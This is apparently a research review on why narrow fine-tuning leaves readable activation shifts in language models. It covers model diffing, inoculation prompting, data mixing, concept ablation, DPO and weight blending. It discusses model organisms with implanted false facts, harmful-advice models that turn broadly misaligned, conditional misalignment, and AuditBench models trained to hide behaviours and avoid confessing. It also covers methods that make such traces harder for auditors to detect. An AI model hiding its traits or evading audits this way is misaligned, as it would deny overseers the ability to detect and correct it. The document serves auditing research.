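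*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that implanted behaviours are concentrated in the dominant direction of the weight changes. That is compatible with this account, because the effect of a single-direction weight change, such as b(a·h), can still vary with the input.

The comparison may understate how much information the shift carries. In Minder and colleagues' setup, the agent initially receives only the first 200 characters of each steered answer, which may include little more than the title of a baking manual. Longer extracts might contain more of the false facts, but the tuned model's own weights could have supplied them. The cleaner test is to steer the original model and count the false facts in its output.

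Some of what the contrastive method recovers is clearly more than a concept the model already had. The training documents, which were written by a language model, repeatedly cite the same fictional expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez. She appears in 25 to 56 per cent of the documents on four of the five topics. She also appears in the contrastive texts on all five, in roles including neurologist, software executive and chemist. There is no reason to expect that the original models linked her with Roman concrete.

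The cake models are the odd case, because only 0.5 per cent of their training documents mention her but 49 per cent of the texts do. Brzozowski and colleagues suspect that a different version of the generating model was involved, but couldn't confirm it. Another possibility is that the cake models learned to produce machine-written expert documents, and that the name comes with that style. The contrast wouldn't remove the name, because a token's weight equals its ordinary probability wherever the two models agree on that probability. One could check this explanation by having the original models continue a cake manual from "By Dr."

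The examples in a narrow data set may also not share a concept that a single word can express. Brzozowski and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on four sets of questions about cause, effect and time. On the versions without written-out reasoning, their method scored 5 every time, while the activation readout scored 1 or 2. The examples in each set share a task and a question format more than a subject. These models may still have a constant shift, but if it encodes something like "choose between two hypotheses", a list of tokens is a poor way to read it.

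### Supplying the concept during training

If training raises an expectation because the data are surprising, then the model should learn less from less surprising data. Inoculation prompting makes the data less surprising by including an instruction to show an unwanted trait in the prompts used for training. The instruction is left out when the model is used.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that instructions work only if their meaning fits the trait. It proposes that a fitting instruction narrows the gap between how strongly the model shows the trait before training and how strongly the training data show it. Training then puts less pressure on the model to show the trait everywhere, and the model may learn to show it only when the context triggers it.

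In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in a deliberately simple setting. In one case, the training answers were both playful and brief, and the instruction was to be brief. The resulting model was almost as playful as one trained without the instruction, but it learned almost none of the brevity.

The baking example shows how this could work. Without an instruction, training adds 3.21 to the log-odds of baking words, which raises their expected share from 1 to 20 per cent. Suppose an instruction such as "write a baking manual" already raises the expected share to 15 per cent. Training then adds only 0.35, and when the instruction is removed, the expected share is about 1.4 per cent instead of 20. If the instruction raises the share too far, to 30 per cent, training subtracts 0.54, and the expected share without the instruction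 falls below its original 1 per cent. Wichers and colleagues saw a case like this, which they call overinoculation.

An instruction can bring out a trait only if the model is able and willing to produce it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites Wichers and colleagues' finding that instructions work better the more strongly they bring out the trait. In its own experiments on harmful advice, the instructions often failed to bring out the trait, possibly because the models refused. The researchers tried ten rewordings of one instruction, and the best asked the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

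That wording suggests the concept may be a character as well as a subject. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that persona features inside a model can control emergent misalignment. Chen and colleagues studied similar directions, called persona vectors, and how to use them to control character traits during fine-tuning. One of Minder and colleagues' risky-finance models is consistent with this. Its decoded tokens, such as "stocks", "options" and "investments", name only the field. But when the researchers steered the model and asked for the barista joke, its answer began "Triple the risk to make returns?" The shift seems to encode an attitude that the decoded tokens don't show.

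Inoculation fits the semantic-prior explanation well, but it isn't evidence against the overfitting explanation. An instruction that evokes the concept also reduces how much a constant shift could lower the loss, so both explanations predict a smaller shift. The technique is also less selective than the baking example implies. In *Inoculation Prompting*, inoculating models against writing in Spanish changed how much they learned to write in capitals, for reasons that remain unclear.

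### Do the two explanations compete?

The overfitting and semantic-prior explanations are mostly compatible. The first accounts for why a constant shift lowers the loss, and the second accounts for what the shift contains. The derivation of the shift suggests why the two should go together. Training computes the gradient at the middle layer by working backwards through the later layers, which at the first step are still those of the original model. The gradient therefore favours directions that those layers already turn into the right predictions. If a "baking" direction already makes baking words more likely, moving along it is an easy way to lower the loss.

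But a shift can help a model fit its training data without encoding any concept. Models trained on number lists from a model steered with a random vector learned that vector, although it had no recognisable meaning. Blank and colleagues found that training also transferred vectors for baby talk and Gen Z slang, but not the styles themselves, which the vectors rarely produced even in the steered model. The semantic-prior explanation therefore can't account for why constant shifts form in general, only for which one forms when the model can already represent what the training examples share.

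A simple check for the cake models would be to find a baking direction in the original model, by comparing its activations on baking texts and other texts, and then measure how much of the shift from fine-tuning lies along it. A large overlap would support the semantic-prior explanation, but the shift could still harm the model's performance on other text.

To separate the explanations, researchers would need to fine-tune the model on a subject it can't already represent. They could invent a craft with its own tools, materials and vocabulary, and write documents about it that are as numerous and as similar to one another as the cake documents. Overfitting would explain the shift without the semantic prior if training produced an equally strong constant shift, removing it raised the loss on the new documents and lowered it on web text, and adding it to the original model produced nothing recognisable.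 If the shift instead consisted mostly of familiar concepts, such as "craft" and "instruction manual", or stayed weak until the model had learned the new vocabulary, an existing concept would affect both whether the shift forms and what it contains.

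## Why does mixing in pretraining or chat data remove most of the shift?

If a constant shift survives because nothing in the training data opposes it, adding ordinary text should weaken it. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues added web text to the training sets of their false-fact models, and most of the readable shift disappeared, faster than we would expect from simply diluting the topic.

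### Adding web text to the false documents

The researchers kept the 40,000 synthetic documents for each false fact and added between 4,000 pages (a mixing ratio of 1:0.1) and 80,000 pages (1:2) from C4, a public collection of web text. They trained three small models this way and averaged the results over the cake, Kansas and drug-approval facts.

Mixing would be of little use if it kept the models from learning the false facts, so the researchers also measured False Fact Alignment, the average score on three tests of belief. In the first, the model chooses between a true and a false answer. In the second, it answers an open question, and a language model judges which version of the fact the answer fits. In the third, it reads a description of each version and reasons about which is more likely to be true.

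| Model | Readable shift at 1:0.1 | Steering effect at 1:2 | False Fact Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Clearly weaker | Close to baseline | Falls a little |
| Gemma 3 1B | Clearly weaker | Close to baseline | Falls a little |
| Llama 3.2 1B | At baseline | Close to baseline | Falls noticeably |

Adding one web page for every ten fine-tuning documents (a 1:0.1 ratio) was enough to bring Llama's shift down to baseline. In Qwen and Gemma, the shift kept weakening as the researchers added more web text, although a few of Qwen's decoded tokens were still relevant at 1:2. At 1:1, none of the agents averaged above grade 2 in any setting, and a 2 requires only a rough idea of the topic.

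An earlier, smaller test gave the same result. The researchers trained a model on 16,000 documents about the Kansas referendum. An agent with the decoded tokens, the steered text and five questions scored 3. When they added 16,000 web pages to the training data, every agent scored 1, the lowest grade.

Slocum and colleagues mixed varying amounts of web text with 8,000 synthetic documents per fact and averaged the results over six facts. The added text again made the shift harder to read, and False Fact Alignment did not fall much. Training took more computing time, since a 1:1 mixture doubles the number of documents and a 1:2 mixture triples it.

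A model trained only on the false documents also tends to bring up the fact it was taught where it doesn't belong. Asked what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy, for example, a model trained on the drug-approval documents might mention the drug Relyvrio. Mixing in an equal amount of web text made this less common, and the researchers adopted it as part of their standard recipe.

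Llama's loss of alignment is hard to explain, because the mixed model trained on all of the same 40,000 false documents as the unmixed one and so had the same opportunity to learn the facts. The constant shift may have been helping Llama on the belief tests by making it favour anything that resembled its training documents. Alternatively, the mixed model may have learned the facts but associated them more closely with the documents' style, so that a plain question no longer elicited them. Scoring the unmixed model on the same tests with its shift removed would help distinguish between these explanations.

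### Why a lower average isn't enough

The simplest explanation for the weaker shift is that web text makes the topic rarer in the training data. In the worked example with baking words, these words make up 20 per cent of the fine-tuning text and 1 per cent of ordinary text, and the best constant adds 3.21 to their log-odds. If the two kinds of document are equally long, a 1:1 mixture brings the average share of baking words down to 10.5 per cent. The best single constant for the mixture is then

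k = ln(0.105/0.895) − ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ −2.14 + 4.60 ≈ 2.45

The best constant is only about a quarter smaller than before, because the log-odds depend on ratios, and halving the share of baking words still leaves them about ten times as common as the original model predicts. Even at a mixing ratio of 1:2, the best constant is 2.06.

Such a reduction would barely change the readouts, because Patchscope and steering depend on the shift's direction, not its size. Suppose the shift consists of a baking component of length 3.21 and an unrelated component of length 1 at right angles to it. The shift's cosine similarity with the pure baking direction is then about 0.95. If mixing reduced the baking component to 2.06 and left the other unchanged, the similarity would still be 0.90, and the decoded tokens should be much the same.

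The narrowness of the data also falls too slowly to explain the drop in the shift. Minder and colleagues measure narrowness as the average similarity between pairs of training texts, which decreases as they add web pages. Suppose two synthetic documents have a similarity of 0.6 and every other pair has 0.1. With one web page for every ten synthetic documents (1:0.1), about 83 per cent of pairs would still consist of two synthetic documents, and the average similarity would be 0.51. Narrowness would have fallen by only about a seventh, while the shift falls to baseline.

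The constant of 2.45 is also a bad compromise. It makes the model predict baking words 10.5 per cent of the time on every text, which is too low for the cake documents and too high for the web pages. A model that always knew which kind of text it was reading could use 20 per cent for one and 1 per cent for the other. Its average loss would be lower by about 0.058 nats per token:

0.336 − (0.500 + 0.056)/2 ≈ 0.058

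The first number is the loss with the compromise, and the two in brackets are the losses with the right share for each kind of text. The reduction in loss is zero when every document is about cake, because there is only one kind of text. Training on a mix therefore pushes the model to make its predictions about baking depend on the text.

### Learning which text is which

This doesn't yet explain why the shift shrinks at the first few tokens, where Minder and colleagues measured it. An opening "The" doesn't indicate whether a baking manual or a football report will follow. At a 1:1 mix, the best estimate of the frequency of baking words at that point is still 10.5 per cent, which requires the full constant of 2.45. If training optimized the prediction at each position separately, the shift should therefore survive at these tokens.

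Mixing in pretraining or chat data probably removes most of the shift because the same weights process the beginning of a text and everything after it. Suppose the model can add a constant k to the log-odds of baking words at every token, and an extra amount m wherever the text so far looks like a synthetic document. Suppose also that the first five tokens, which make up 1 per cent of a 500-token document, don't show whether the text is synthetic, and that the model always identifies it correctly from the sixth token on.

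Inside a cake document, m can supply whatever k doesn't, since only the total has to be 3.21. That leaves k to fit the remaining tokens, which are the first five of every document and the rest of every web page. At 1:1, the average share of baking words among these is

(0.01 × 10.5% + 0.495 × 1%) / 0.505 ≈ 1.19%

and the best k is only 0.17. The table compares this with the best constant for a model that can't tell the documents apart.

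| Mixing ratio | Average share of baking words | Best constant, documents not told apart | Best constant, documents told apart from the sixth token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:0 | 20.0% | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| 1:0.1 | 18.3% | 3.10 | 1.02 |
| 1:0.5 | 13.7% | 2.75 | 0.32 |
| 1:1 | 10.5% | 2.45 | 0.17 |
| 1:2 | 7.3% | 2.06 | 0.09 |

The last column drops steeply at 1:0.1 and is close to zero by 1:1, roughly as in the experiments. The model also keeps all its baking knowledge inside cake documents, which fits the modest fall in False Fact Alignment for Qwen and Gemma.

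With k at 0.17, the model underestimates the probability of baking words in the first five tokens. It could correct this by learning a separate adjustment for the start of a text, but this would help so few tokens that it would lower the average loss by only about 0.0015 nats per token. Telling the documents apart lowers the loss by roughly forty times as much, so training puts little pressure on the model to restore the shift at the start.

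The example makes the task too easy by assuming that a model recognises every document by the sixth token. A real model that relied on baking words alone would be slow to rule out a cake document, because each word that isn't about baking lowers the odds by only a fifth. Ten such words would still leave a probability of about 11 per cent. But the example also leaves out cues that make the task easier, since synthetic documents have distinctive headings, vocabulary and tone that a model may pick up on within the first few words.

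#### A tag that identifies the false documents

In one experiment, Slocum and colleagues put the same short tag at the start of every synthetic document and left the web pages untagged. They excluded the tag from the loss, so the model learned to use it as context but not to generate it. The tag distinguishes the two kinds of document from the start, so if the explanation above is right, a constant shift should be even less useful to the model.

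Tagging reduced unwanted mentions of the false fact further than web text alone did, and the models largely retained it. When the researchers kept the tag but removed the web pages, unwanted mentions increased again. This is expected if the contrast matters, because a tag on every training document doesn't help distinguish any of them.

The researchers give a similar explanation. A constant bias towards the false fact is useful because so many of the documents begin with it, while the tag teaches the model to bring up the fact only when the tag is present. Their final models, trained with both the tag and the web text, still mentioned the subject of the false fact somewhat more often than the original model.

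These comparisons counted mentions in the models' answers, so they are less direct evidence about the activations. Measuring the constant shift in the tagged models would be a more direct test. The tag removes the ambiguity at the start of the text, so the shift should be weaker than in untagged models with the same mixing ratio.

The Llama result is the main difficulty for this account. At a 1:0.1 mix, the example still predicts a constant of 1.02, about a third of the original, but Llama's shift was already at baseline. Llama can't use its start marker to distinguish the fine-tuning documents from the mixed-in text, because every text begins with the same marker. Either Llama learned to rely on the documents' style unusually well, or some of its shift remained where the readouts couldn't detect it.

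### What the readouts can miss

A shift can become unreadable while much of it remains. Token relevance counts only the top 20 tokens, so a baking word that falls from 15th place to 25th no longer counts toward the score. The readouts also rescale the shift, so a word can fall in rank either because the baking part has shrunk or because something else in the shift has grown.

Mixing probably shrinks the baking component of the shift and also enlarges the unrelated component. A model trained on 80,000 web pages as well as 40,000 cake documents also adapts to the web pages, which can add a constant shift of its own. In the example with an unrelated component of length 1, reducing the baking component to 0.17 would lower the shift's similarity with the baking direction from 0.95 to 0.17. If the unrelated component also doubled, the similarity would fall to about 0.08.

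Kocher and colleagues found signs of such competition in the models' outputs. In models trained with more web text in the mixture, tokens related to the false facts were less prominent, and in many cases pornographic and vulgar tokens were more prominent. They suggest that the web text contains a lot of crude language, which earlier training had taught the chat models to suppress. Whatever the cause, these tokens take up places in a ranked list that baking words might otherwise fill.

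Their comparison of methods on Qwen3 1.7B cake models, with mixing ratios from 1:0 to 1:2, is the best evidence that some of the topic remains after mixing. At every ratio, counting the tokens whose scores rose on web text revealed significantly more relevant tokens than applying the logit lens to the activation difference. An agent given the resulting list also scored higher at every ratio. So a mixed model can still detectably favor baking words on unrelated text when the activation readout shows little of that preference.

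The output-based method has an advantage over the activation readout because small but frequent increases accumulate in its counts, while the readout reduces each average vector to a short list. The output-based method also measures changes that arise in later layers or depend on the context. The result therefore shows that a trace remains on unrelated text after mixing, but not that the trace is a constant shift at the middle layer.

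#### Removing the shift from a mixed model

Minder and colleagues also repeated their removal test on models trained with a 1:2 mixture. Removing the shift raised the loss on the fine-tuning data about half as much as it did in the unmixed models.

The mixed models had trained for three times as many steps, so their activations had more opportunity to move away from those of the original model. Restoring the original model's values should therefore disrupt the mixed models more and raise their loss. The effect was still smaller, which the researchers take as a sign that mixing does weaken the shift.

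Half is a lot for a shift that the readouts barely detect, but the test doesn't show that half of the constant remains. Removing the direction also removes any response to cake text that lies along it. In the example with k and m, a mixed model has almost no constant but adds the full 3.21 inside a cake document. If k and m act along the same direction, removing that direction would hurt the mixed model as much as the unmixed one. The researchers also ran the random control directions only on the unmixed models, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining effect comes from general disruption.

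The slight rise in the mixed models' loss on web text is easier to interpret. A constant that makes web pages harder to predict can't easily persist when two thirds of the training documents are web pages, so any constant that remains is either neutral or useful for predicting them.

### Does the shift form at all?

Adding web text and training for fewer steps both make the shift less readable, but may do so in different ways. In an online discussion, a reader asked Minder and colleagues whether gradually blending the original model's weights with the tuned model's would make the shift grow smoothly. They expected blending to resemble a lower learning rate or fewer training steps, but argued that mixing in unrelated text is fundamentally different because that text is there from the start. With cake documents alone, even the first batch pushes the model towards a constant bias. With a mixture,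 this bias is no longer the best solution, so they expected the first update to contain little or none of it.

The distinction between shortening the route and changing the destination is a good one. A shorter run on cake documents stops the model on its way to a baking bias, while a mixture leads it somewhere else. But the worked example doesn't support the claim about the first update. At the first step, the gradient on k is:

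| Mixing ratio | Gradient on k at the first step |
|---|---|
| 1:0 | −0.19 |
| 1:0.1 | −0.17 |
| 1:1 | −0.095 |
| 1:2 | −0.063 |

A negative gradient raises k. The original model already predicts web text well, so the web pages contribute a gradient of about zero at the start. They therefore only dilute the first push from the cake documents, halving it at a 1:1 ratio of cake documents to web pages and barely weakening it at 1:0.1. The web pages start to push k back down only after it has risen and the model has begun to predict baking words in football reports.

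The optimiser could reduce the difference further. Adam, a common choice for fine-tuning, divides each weight's gradient by a measure of its recent size, so halving every gradient leaves the first step almost unchanged.

On this account, the shift in a mixed model should appear early in training and then fade. At first, k and m grow together because both improve the predictions on cake documents. Once k begins to damage the predictions on web pages, training lowers k, and m replaces it. If the researchers' argument is right, the shift should instead stay weak throughout. Measuring the shift in copies of a 1:1 model saved during training would show which account is right and would need no new methods. This matters in practice because, if the shift does fade, stopping a mixed run too early might leave a larger shift than a longer run would.

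### Bad advice mixed with ordinary chat

The models trained on harmful advice allow a different test, because they are also conspicuously misaligned in general, and this misalignment might depend on the shift. Minder and colleagues retrained them on the same financial, medical and extreme-sports advice mixed with unrelated conversations from UltraChat, a public collection of chat data. If a constant shift towards bad advice causes the wider misalignment, weakening the shift should make the models behave better.

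Mixing weakened the shift, but less than it did in the false-fact models. An agent given the decoded tokens and steered text still scored higher on the mixed models than an agent that could only ask the model 50 questions.

Mixing had much less effect on the misalignment than on the shift. The researchers scored the models' answers for alignment and coherence, then calculated the proportion of coherent answers that were badly misaligned. For some kinds of advice, mixing reduced this proportion slightly. The kind of advice mattered far more, with financial advice producing the most misalignment and medical advice the least. Coherence was similar with and without mixing, so the mixed models weren't giving more confused answers.

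This is evidence against a close link between the readable shift and emergent misalignment. It agrees with the steering experiments by Cao, Lou and colleagues, in which an average shift from insecure-code training caused almost no harmful answers until they enlarged it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because part of the shift survived the mixing and even a small remainder might be enough to cause misalignment. A more direct test would be to remove the shift from a bad-advice model and ask it the same questions, but nobody seems to have tried this.

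The persistence of misalignment also counts against the idea that a model trained on mixed data always learns to separate the two kinds. UltraChat consists of ordinary questions with ordinary answers, so a model that separated them perfectly would give reckless advice about money or medicine and behave normally otherwise, but these models continued to misbehave outside those topics.

In other experiments, the sorting did seem to happen. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained on a mixture of misaligned and benign data behaved well on typical evaluations, but became misaligned when a prompt contained cues from the misaligned examples. One of the mixtures combined insecure code with benign data from a different source, with a different format and subject matter.

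That difference in format may explain why the two sets of results diverge. Code is easy to distinguish from conversation, so a model can learn to misbehave only on code. Bad medical advice and UltraChat both consist of a user's questions and an assistant's answers, so they are harder to tell apart. If this explanation is right, the type of added data should matter as well as the amount. Data that look very different from the fine-tuning examples should remove more of the constant shift, but should also make it easier for the model to limit what it learned to prompts containing a cue. One could test this by mixing the same bad advice with web text for one model and with similar-looking good advice for another, then comparing the shift and the misalignment with and without cues in the prompt.

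## What else weakens the shift, and what does it cost?

Besides mixing in unrelated data, researchers have tried training on fewer documents, training on preferences between answers, blocking the shift's directions during training, and blending the tuned weights with the original ones.

### Fewer training examples

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues retrained Qwen3 1.7B on smaller sets of the cake and Kansas documents. The decoded tokens and steered text revealed much less about the training, but False Fact Alignment, which measures how well the models learned the false facts, also fell.

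For this model, using a smaller training set is a worse trade-off than mixing, which lowered False Fact Alignment only a little. This is probably because every cake document pushes the model towards baking words, while only some mention the 450°F oven or the frozen butter. If so, the model needs fewer documents to learn the general bias than to learn each fact, and shrinking the training set should weaken its learning of the facts at least as quickly as it weakens the shift.

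### Blocking the shift during training

Casademunt and colleagues devised a more targeted method, concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes chosen directions from the activations while the model trains. Minder and colleagues chose the average activation differences at the first five token positions. On every training pass, they subtracted the part of the middle-layer activation that lies along these directions:

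new h = h − P h

Here P is the projection onto the span of the five directions. Later layers receive nothing along those directions, so shifting the activations along them can't lower the loss. The subtraction also removes those directions from the gradient. If g is the gradient just after the subtraction, earlier layers receive only g − P g. The method takes two training runs, because finding the directions requires an ordinary fine-tune first.

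The researchers tried this on three small models and three false facts. The shift weakened only modestly and remained readable in all three models. By the agent's grades, the method helped in only one. Casademunt assisted with these tests, so the researchers are unlikely to have misapplied the method.

Training may have shifted the activations along other directions. Suppose the average push towards baking words has a length of 1 at the middle layer, and its component in the blocked space has a length of 0.8. The remaining component has a length of √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6 and still points the same way for every document, so the model can reach the same bias with a shift along it about 1.7 times as long. The five blocked directions may also overlap heavily. In the cake model based on Qwen3 1.7B, the shift's direction was roughly constant after the first token, so blocking the directions from five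 positions may have removed little more than two important ones.

The ablation also doesn't penalise movement along the blocked directions; it only stops that movement from affecting the loss. A change in an early layer that lowers the loss in some other way can therefore also shift the activations along a blocked direction, and this shift would show up once the ablation is off. Mixing web text into the training set does penalise a bias towards cake, which may be why it works better.

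Measuring how much of the surviving shift lies along the five blocked directions would help separate these explanations. Later layers could also add their own bias, but that wouldn't explain a trace at the middle layer. The researchers don't report False Fact Alignment for these models, so we don't know how much, if at all, the models' belief in the false facts weakened.

Another option is to subtract the shift from a finished model while it runs. *The Illusion of Expertise* (2026) describes a test of this for models that handle both images and text. The researchers estimate the constant shift c by giving both models inputs without coherent visual content, such as blank images or random noise. They subtract αc from the tuned model's activations and vary α. For comparison, they separately subtract a random vector and the average shift found in models with other specialities, each scaled to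 the same length as c. Scoring each version on a general benchmark and on the specialist task would show how much expertise the model loses for each gain in general ability.

### Training on preferences

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, compared ordinary supervised fine-tuning with direct preference optimisation (DPO). In DPO, each example contains a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. The loss is

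−ln σ(β(Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected)))

where Δ is the answer's log-probability in the tuned model minus its log-probability in the original, σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability, and β is a constant. Training lowers the loss by widening the gap between the two answers.

In principle, preference training should discourage a constant shift, because it compares a preferred answer with a rejected one, and whatever the two share cancels out. If both discuss baking in the same tone, a general bias towards baking words raises both probabilities by about the same amount and barely changes the loss. Supervised fine-tuning has no rejected answer, so the bias doesn't cancel.

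The experiments can't test this prediction, because even the supervised models had almost no readable shift. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to make biased choices on multiple-choice medical questions. One set of models learned to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman, another to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third to choose low doses for Asian patients. Each training set had 1,500 questions about the relevant kind of patient and 500 about a different kind, for which the correct choice was the unbiased one. The training answers gave only the chosen option, with no explanation. Wang and colleagues kept 163 models that showed the bias often enough with the relevant patients and rarely enough with others.

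They scored activation naturalness as 1 minus the share of Patchscope tokens that a grading model judged relevant to the training objective, so a score of 1 means no relevant tokens. A second score measures how hard it is to tell a model's written reasoning from the original model's, and 1 means the grader did no better than chance. The table gives each recipe's average scores, with chat data mixed in at 1:1 where indicated.

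| Recipe | Activations: age | Activations: race | Activations: gender | Reasoning: age | Reasoning: race | Reasoning: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Supervised + chat | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.804 | 0.759 | 0.785 |
| DPO | 0.992 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.970 | 0.953 | 0.963 |
| DPO + chat | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.887 | 0.935 |
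| DPO + blending | 0.992 | 0.989 | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.982 | 0.962 |

The lowest activation score, 0.989, corresponds to about one relevant token in the 100 decoded from five positions. Even if all the relevant tokens came from one position, token relevance there would be about 5 per cent, far below the 20 to 80 per cent that Minder and colleagues found at the best positions. Supervised training scored at least as high as DPO on all three biases, so these results provide no evidence that preference training weakens the shift.

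The clinical models probably lack a readable shift because the loss covered only the choice of an option. The questions were full of medical vocabulary, but training never rewarded the model for predicting it. The small training set is a less likely explanation, since older models trained on 100,000 yes-or-no decisions about buying cars also show almost no trace. A topic can become readable without appearing in the answers, as it did in the cat-loving model, but there a model that already had the preference wrote all the training data.

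DPO did preserve more of the original model's medical accuracy than supervised training. Measured as a percentage of the original's accuracy, the DPO models' scores were about 10 to 17 points higher. Wang and colleagues suspected that DPO helps because its loss discourages the model from moving far from the original. They tested this by adding an explicit penalty for such movement to supervised training, but medical accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points. Smaller training steps may partly explain DPO's advantage, because its learning rates were about a tenth of those used in supervised training.

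Preference training also needed a supervised loss on the preferred answer to teach the biases, and the DPO recipe in the table includes one. Without it, the average rate of biased choices fell from 63 to 17 per cent for age and from 65 to 17 per cent for race, and at the higher learning rates many models repeated one token or stopped after a few words. The supervised loss fixed this, but it also restores some of the pressure towards whatever the preferred answers have in common.

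### Blending the weights

The last row of the table comes from blending each DPO model's weights with the original model's:

W(blended) = (1 − q) W(original) + q W(tuned)

At q = 1 this gives the tuned model, and at q = 0 the original. With LoRA, the tuned matrix is W(original) + sBA, where s is a fixed scale. Substituting this into the formula gives

W(blended) = W(original) + q s BA

Blending leaves the original weights unchanged and multiplies the adapter by q. The clinical models had s = 2, so blending at q = 0.8 reduces s to 1.6. This requires no further training.

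The worked example with baking words shows why a partial blend can be a good tradeoff. Suppose training adds a constant k to the log-odds of baking words, and blending reduces k in proportion to q.

| q | Constant k | Loss saved on fine-tuning text | Loss added on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.21 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 2.57 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 1.93 | 0.33 | 0.04 |

At q = 0.8, the model keeps about 93 per cent of its gain on the fine-tuning text, but the harm to ordinary text falls by half. Training stops where the loss on the fine-tuning text is nearly flat, so a small step back raises that loss only slightly. The same step lowers the loss on ordinary text much more, because that loss is still steep at this point.

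One of the age-bias models behaved similarly. It made the biased choice about as often at q = 0.8 as at q = 1 (roughly three quarters of the time), and the rate fell below the researchers' threshold of 60 per cent only at q = 0.6 or lower. Its medical accuracy, relative to the original's, rose from 0.82 to 0.97 during the blending. A bias can weaken without changing a multiple-choice answer, because the model's choice changes only when another option overtakes the biased one. If the original model scored another option 2 points higher and fine-tuning added 3 points to the biased option, multiplying that addition by 0.8 would still leave the biased option ahead by 0.4.

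For each bias, blended models had the best average across the five measures of capability and naturalness, but they beat plain DPO by only 0.003 to 0.012. Blending often weakened the bias too much. Only 58 of the 315 blended models met the researchers' standard for the bias, compared with 34 of the 72 plain DPO models, though the blends included values of q as low as 0.5.

The effect of blending on a readable shift remains untested, because the clinical models had almost no readable shift to remove. Patchscope, the usual readout, might also miss an improvement. It rescales the shift, so the decoded tokens stay the same if blending only makes the shift shorter. With adapters in many layers, the effect won't be exactly proportional to q, so the direction may change a little. A fair test on the cake models would have to report the shift's length as well as its tokens.

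### The disagreement over chat data

Minder and colleagues advise mixing in as much unrelated data as possible, provided the model still learns what the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data unless there is another reason to, because it made their models' written reasoning less like the original model's.

To measure this, they had the original and tuned models solve school-level maths problems step by step. They then gave a grading model labelled solutions from both and had it identify which model had written a new one. The reasoning score is 2 × (1 − accuracy), capped at 1. Adding chat data had a real but subtle effect, lowering the score in all six comparisons by 0.028 to 0.157. In the largest drop, from 0.942 to 0.785, the grader's accuracy rose from about 53 to 61 per cent.

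The models had picked up the style of the chat data. Training with Dolci, which is heavily formatted, raised the share of solutions with bullet points from 1.5 per cent in the original model to 11.1 per cent. With UltraFeedback, whose answers are terser, solutions had about half as many lines as the original's. On a triangle problem, for example, the original model began with "Let's call the smallest angle x", while the model trained with UltraFeedback wrote "Let the smallest angle be x". Models trained only on Dolci, without any medical questions, had similarly low reasoning scores, so the chat data alone can lower them.

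This resembles the problem mixing is meant to solve, since the model carries a feature of its training data over to unrelated text. The activation score would not detect such a change because the grader counts only tokens related to the medical bias, so a model with a constant shift towards bullet points could still score 1.

The two groups measured different things on different models. Minder and colleagues mostly added web text to false-fact models that had a strong shift, and measured how readable the shift was and how well the models retained the facts. They didn't test whether written reasoning changed. Wang and colleagues added chat data to models with almost no readable shift, so on that measure mixing could help only a little but could do a lot of harm. Even so, chat data raised the DPO models' medical accuracy on all three biases, but it lowered their overall average by less than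 0.01.

Their advice is therefore sensible for models like the clinical ones, but it isn't much of an argument against mixing when a fine-tune leaves a strong shift. Their reanalysis of older cake-document models is a more direct challenge, since about 25 per cent of decoded tokens were relevant with mixing and 22.5 per cent without it.

The source of the added data may matter as much as the amount. Researchers could have the original model write the chat replies before fine-tuning, much like the self-generated replay data in *Forgetting in Language Models*. Training on those replies would still penalise a constant bias towards cake, but it would not teach the model a new style.

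## What does the shift mean for research on narrowly tuned models?

Suppose a researcher uses the cake model to test a new technique for finding hidden traits, and the technique correctly detects something about baking. This is a weak test, because narrow training has pushed the model's activations towards baking on every text. A trait acquired in broad training might leave no such trace, and the technique might then find nothing.

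In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues warn that the traces in model organisms are artificially strong compared with what realistic training would leave. They remain optimistic about model organisms, provided researchers build them under harder and more realistic conditions.

The warning matters more for some studies than for others. The blog post *on model organisms 1* distinguishes studying an intervention to show its effects from studying a model because it has a particular property. A single example is enough to show that training on bad medical advice can cause wider misalignment, but testing a detector requires models that resemble those it will be used on.

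### The case for and against narrow organisms

Cloud and Slocum (2025) raised the concern in *Narrow finetuning is different*, before Minder and colleagues published their measurements. Slocum wanted to use models fine-tuned on false facts as practice targets for auditors, but the models brought up the false facts in conversations that barely touched on them, which made the task too easy. Minder and Dumas then found traces of the facts in an informal logit-lens analysis, before anyone asked a relevant question.

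The authors note that the loss does not measure most of a model's behaviour, and they also suspect that what a model learns from narrow training is fragile. A researcher who had worked on password-locked models, which show an ability only when given a password, reported in a comment that a toy version was more fragile after fine-tuning than after training from scratch. The researcher guessed that the published estimates of the number of training examples needed were too low by a factor of two to ten.

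Researchers can still check an auditor's findings on a model organism because they know what it was trained to do. If an auditor reports a hidden motive in a commercial model, nobody may be able to tell whether it is real or a false alarm. Model organisms also take few resources to make, and researchers can compare them with the original model.

Cloud and Slocum add that some deployed models are narrowly tuned, since companies let customers fine-tune models on their own data. A future model that schemes against its developers might also show traces of scheming in unrelated contexts, which would make a salient trait realistic.

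Researchers could use narrowly tuned models as an easy test, in which success proves little but failure is strong evidence against a technique. This works only if the side effects of narrow training always make detection easier.

### The same behaviour from different training

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. Of the four models for each behaviour, two learned it from documents describing it and two from conversations demonstrating it. Within each pair, one model learned not to confess by imitating evasive answers, while the other's training also penalised confessions.

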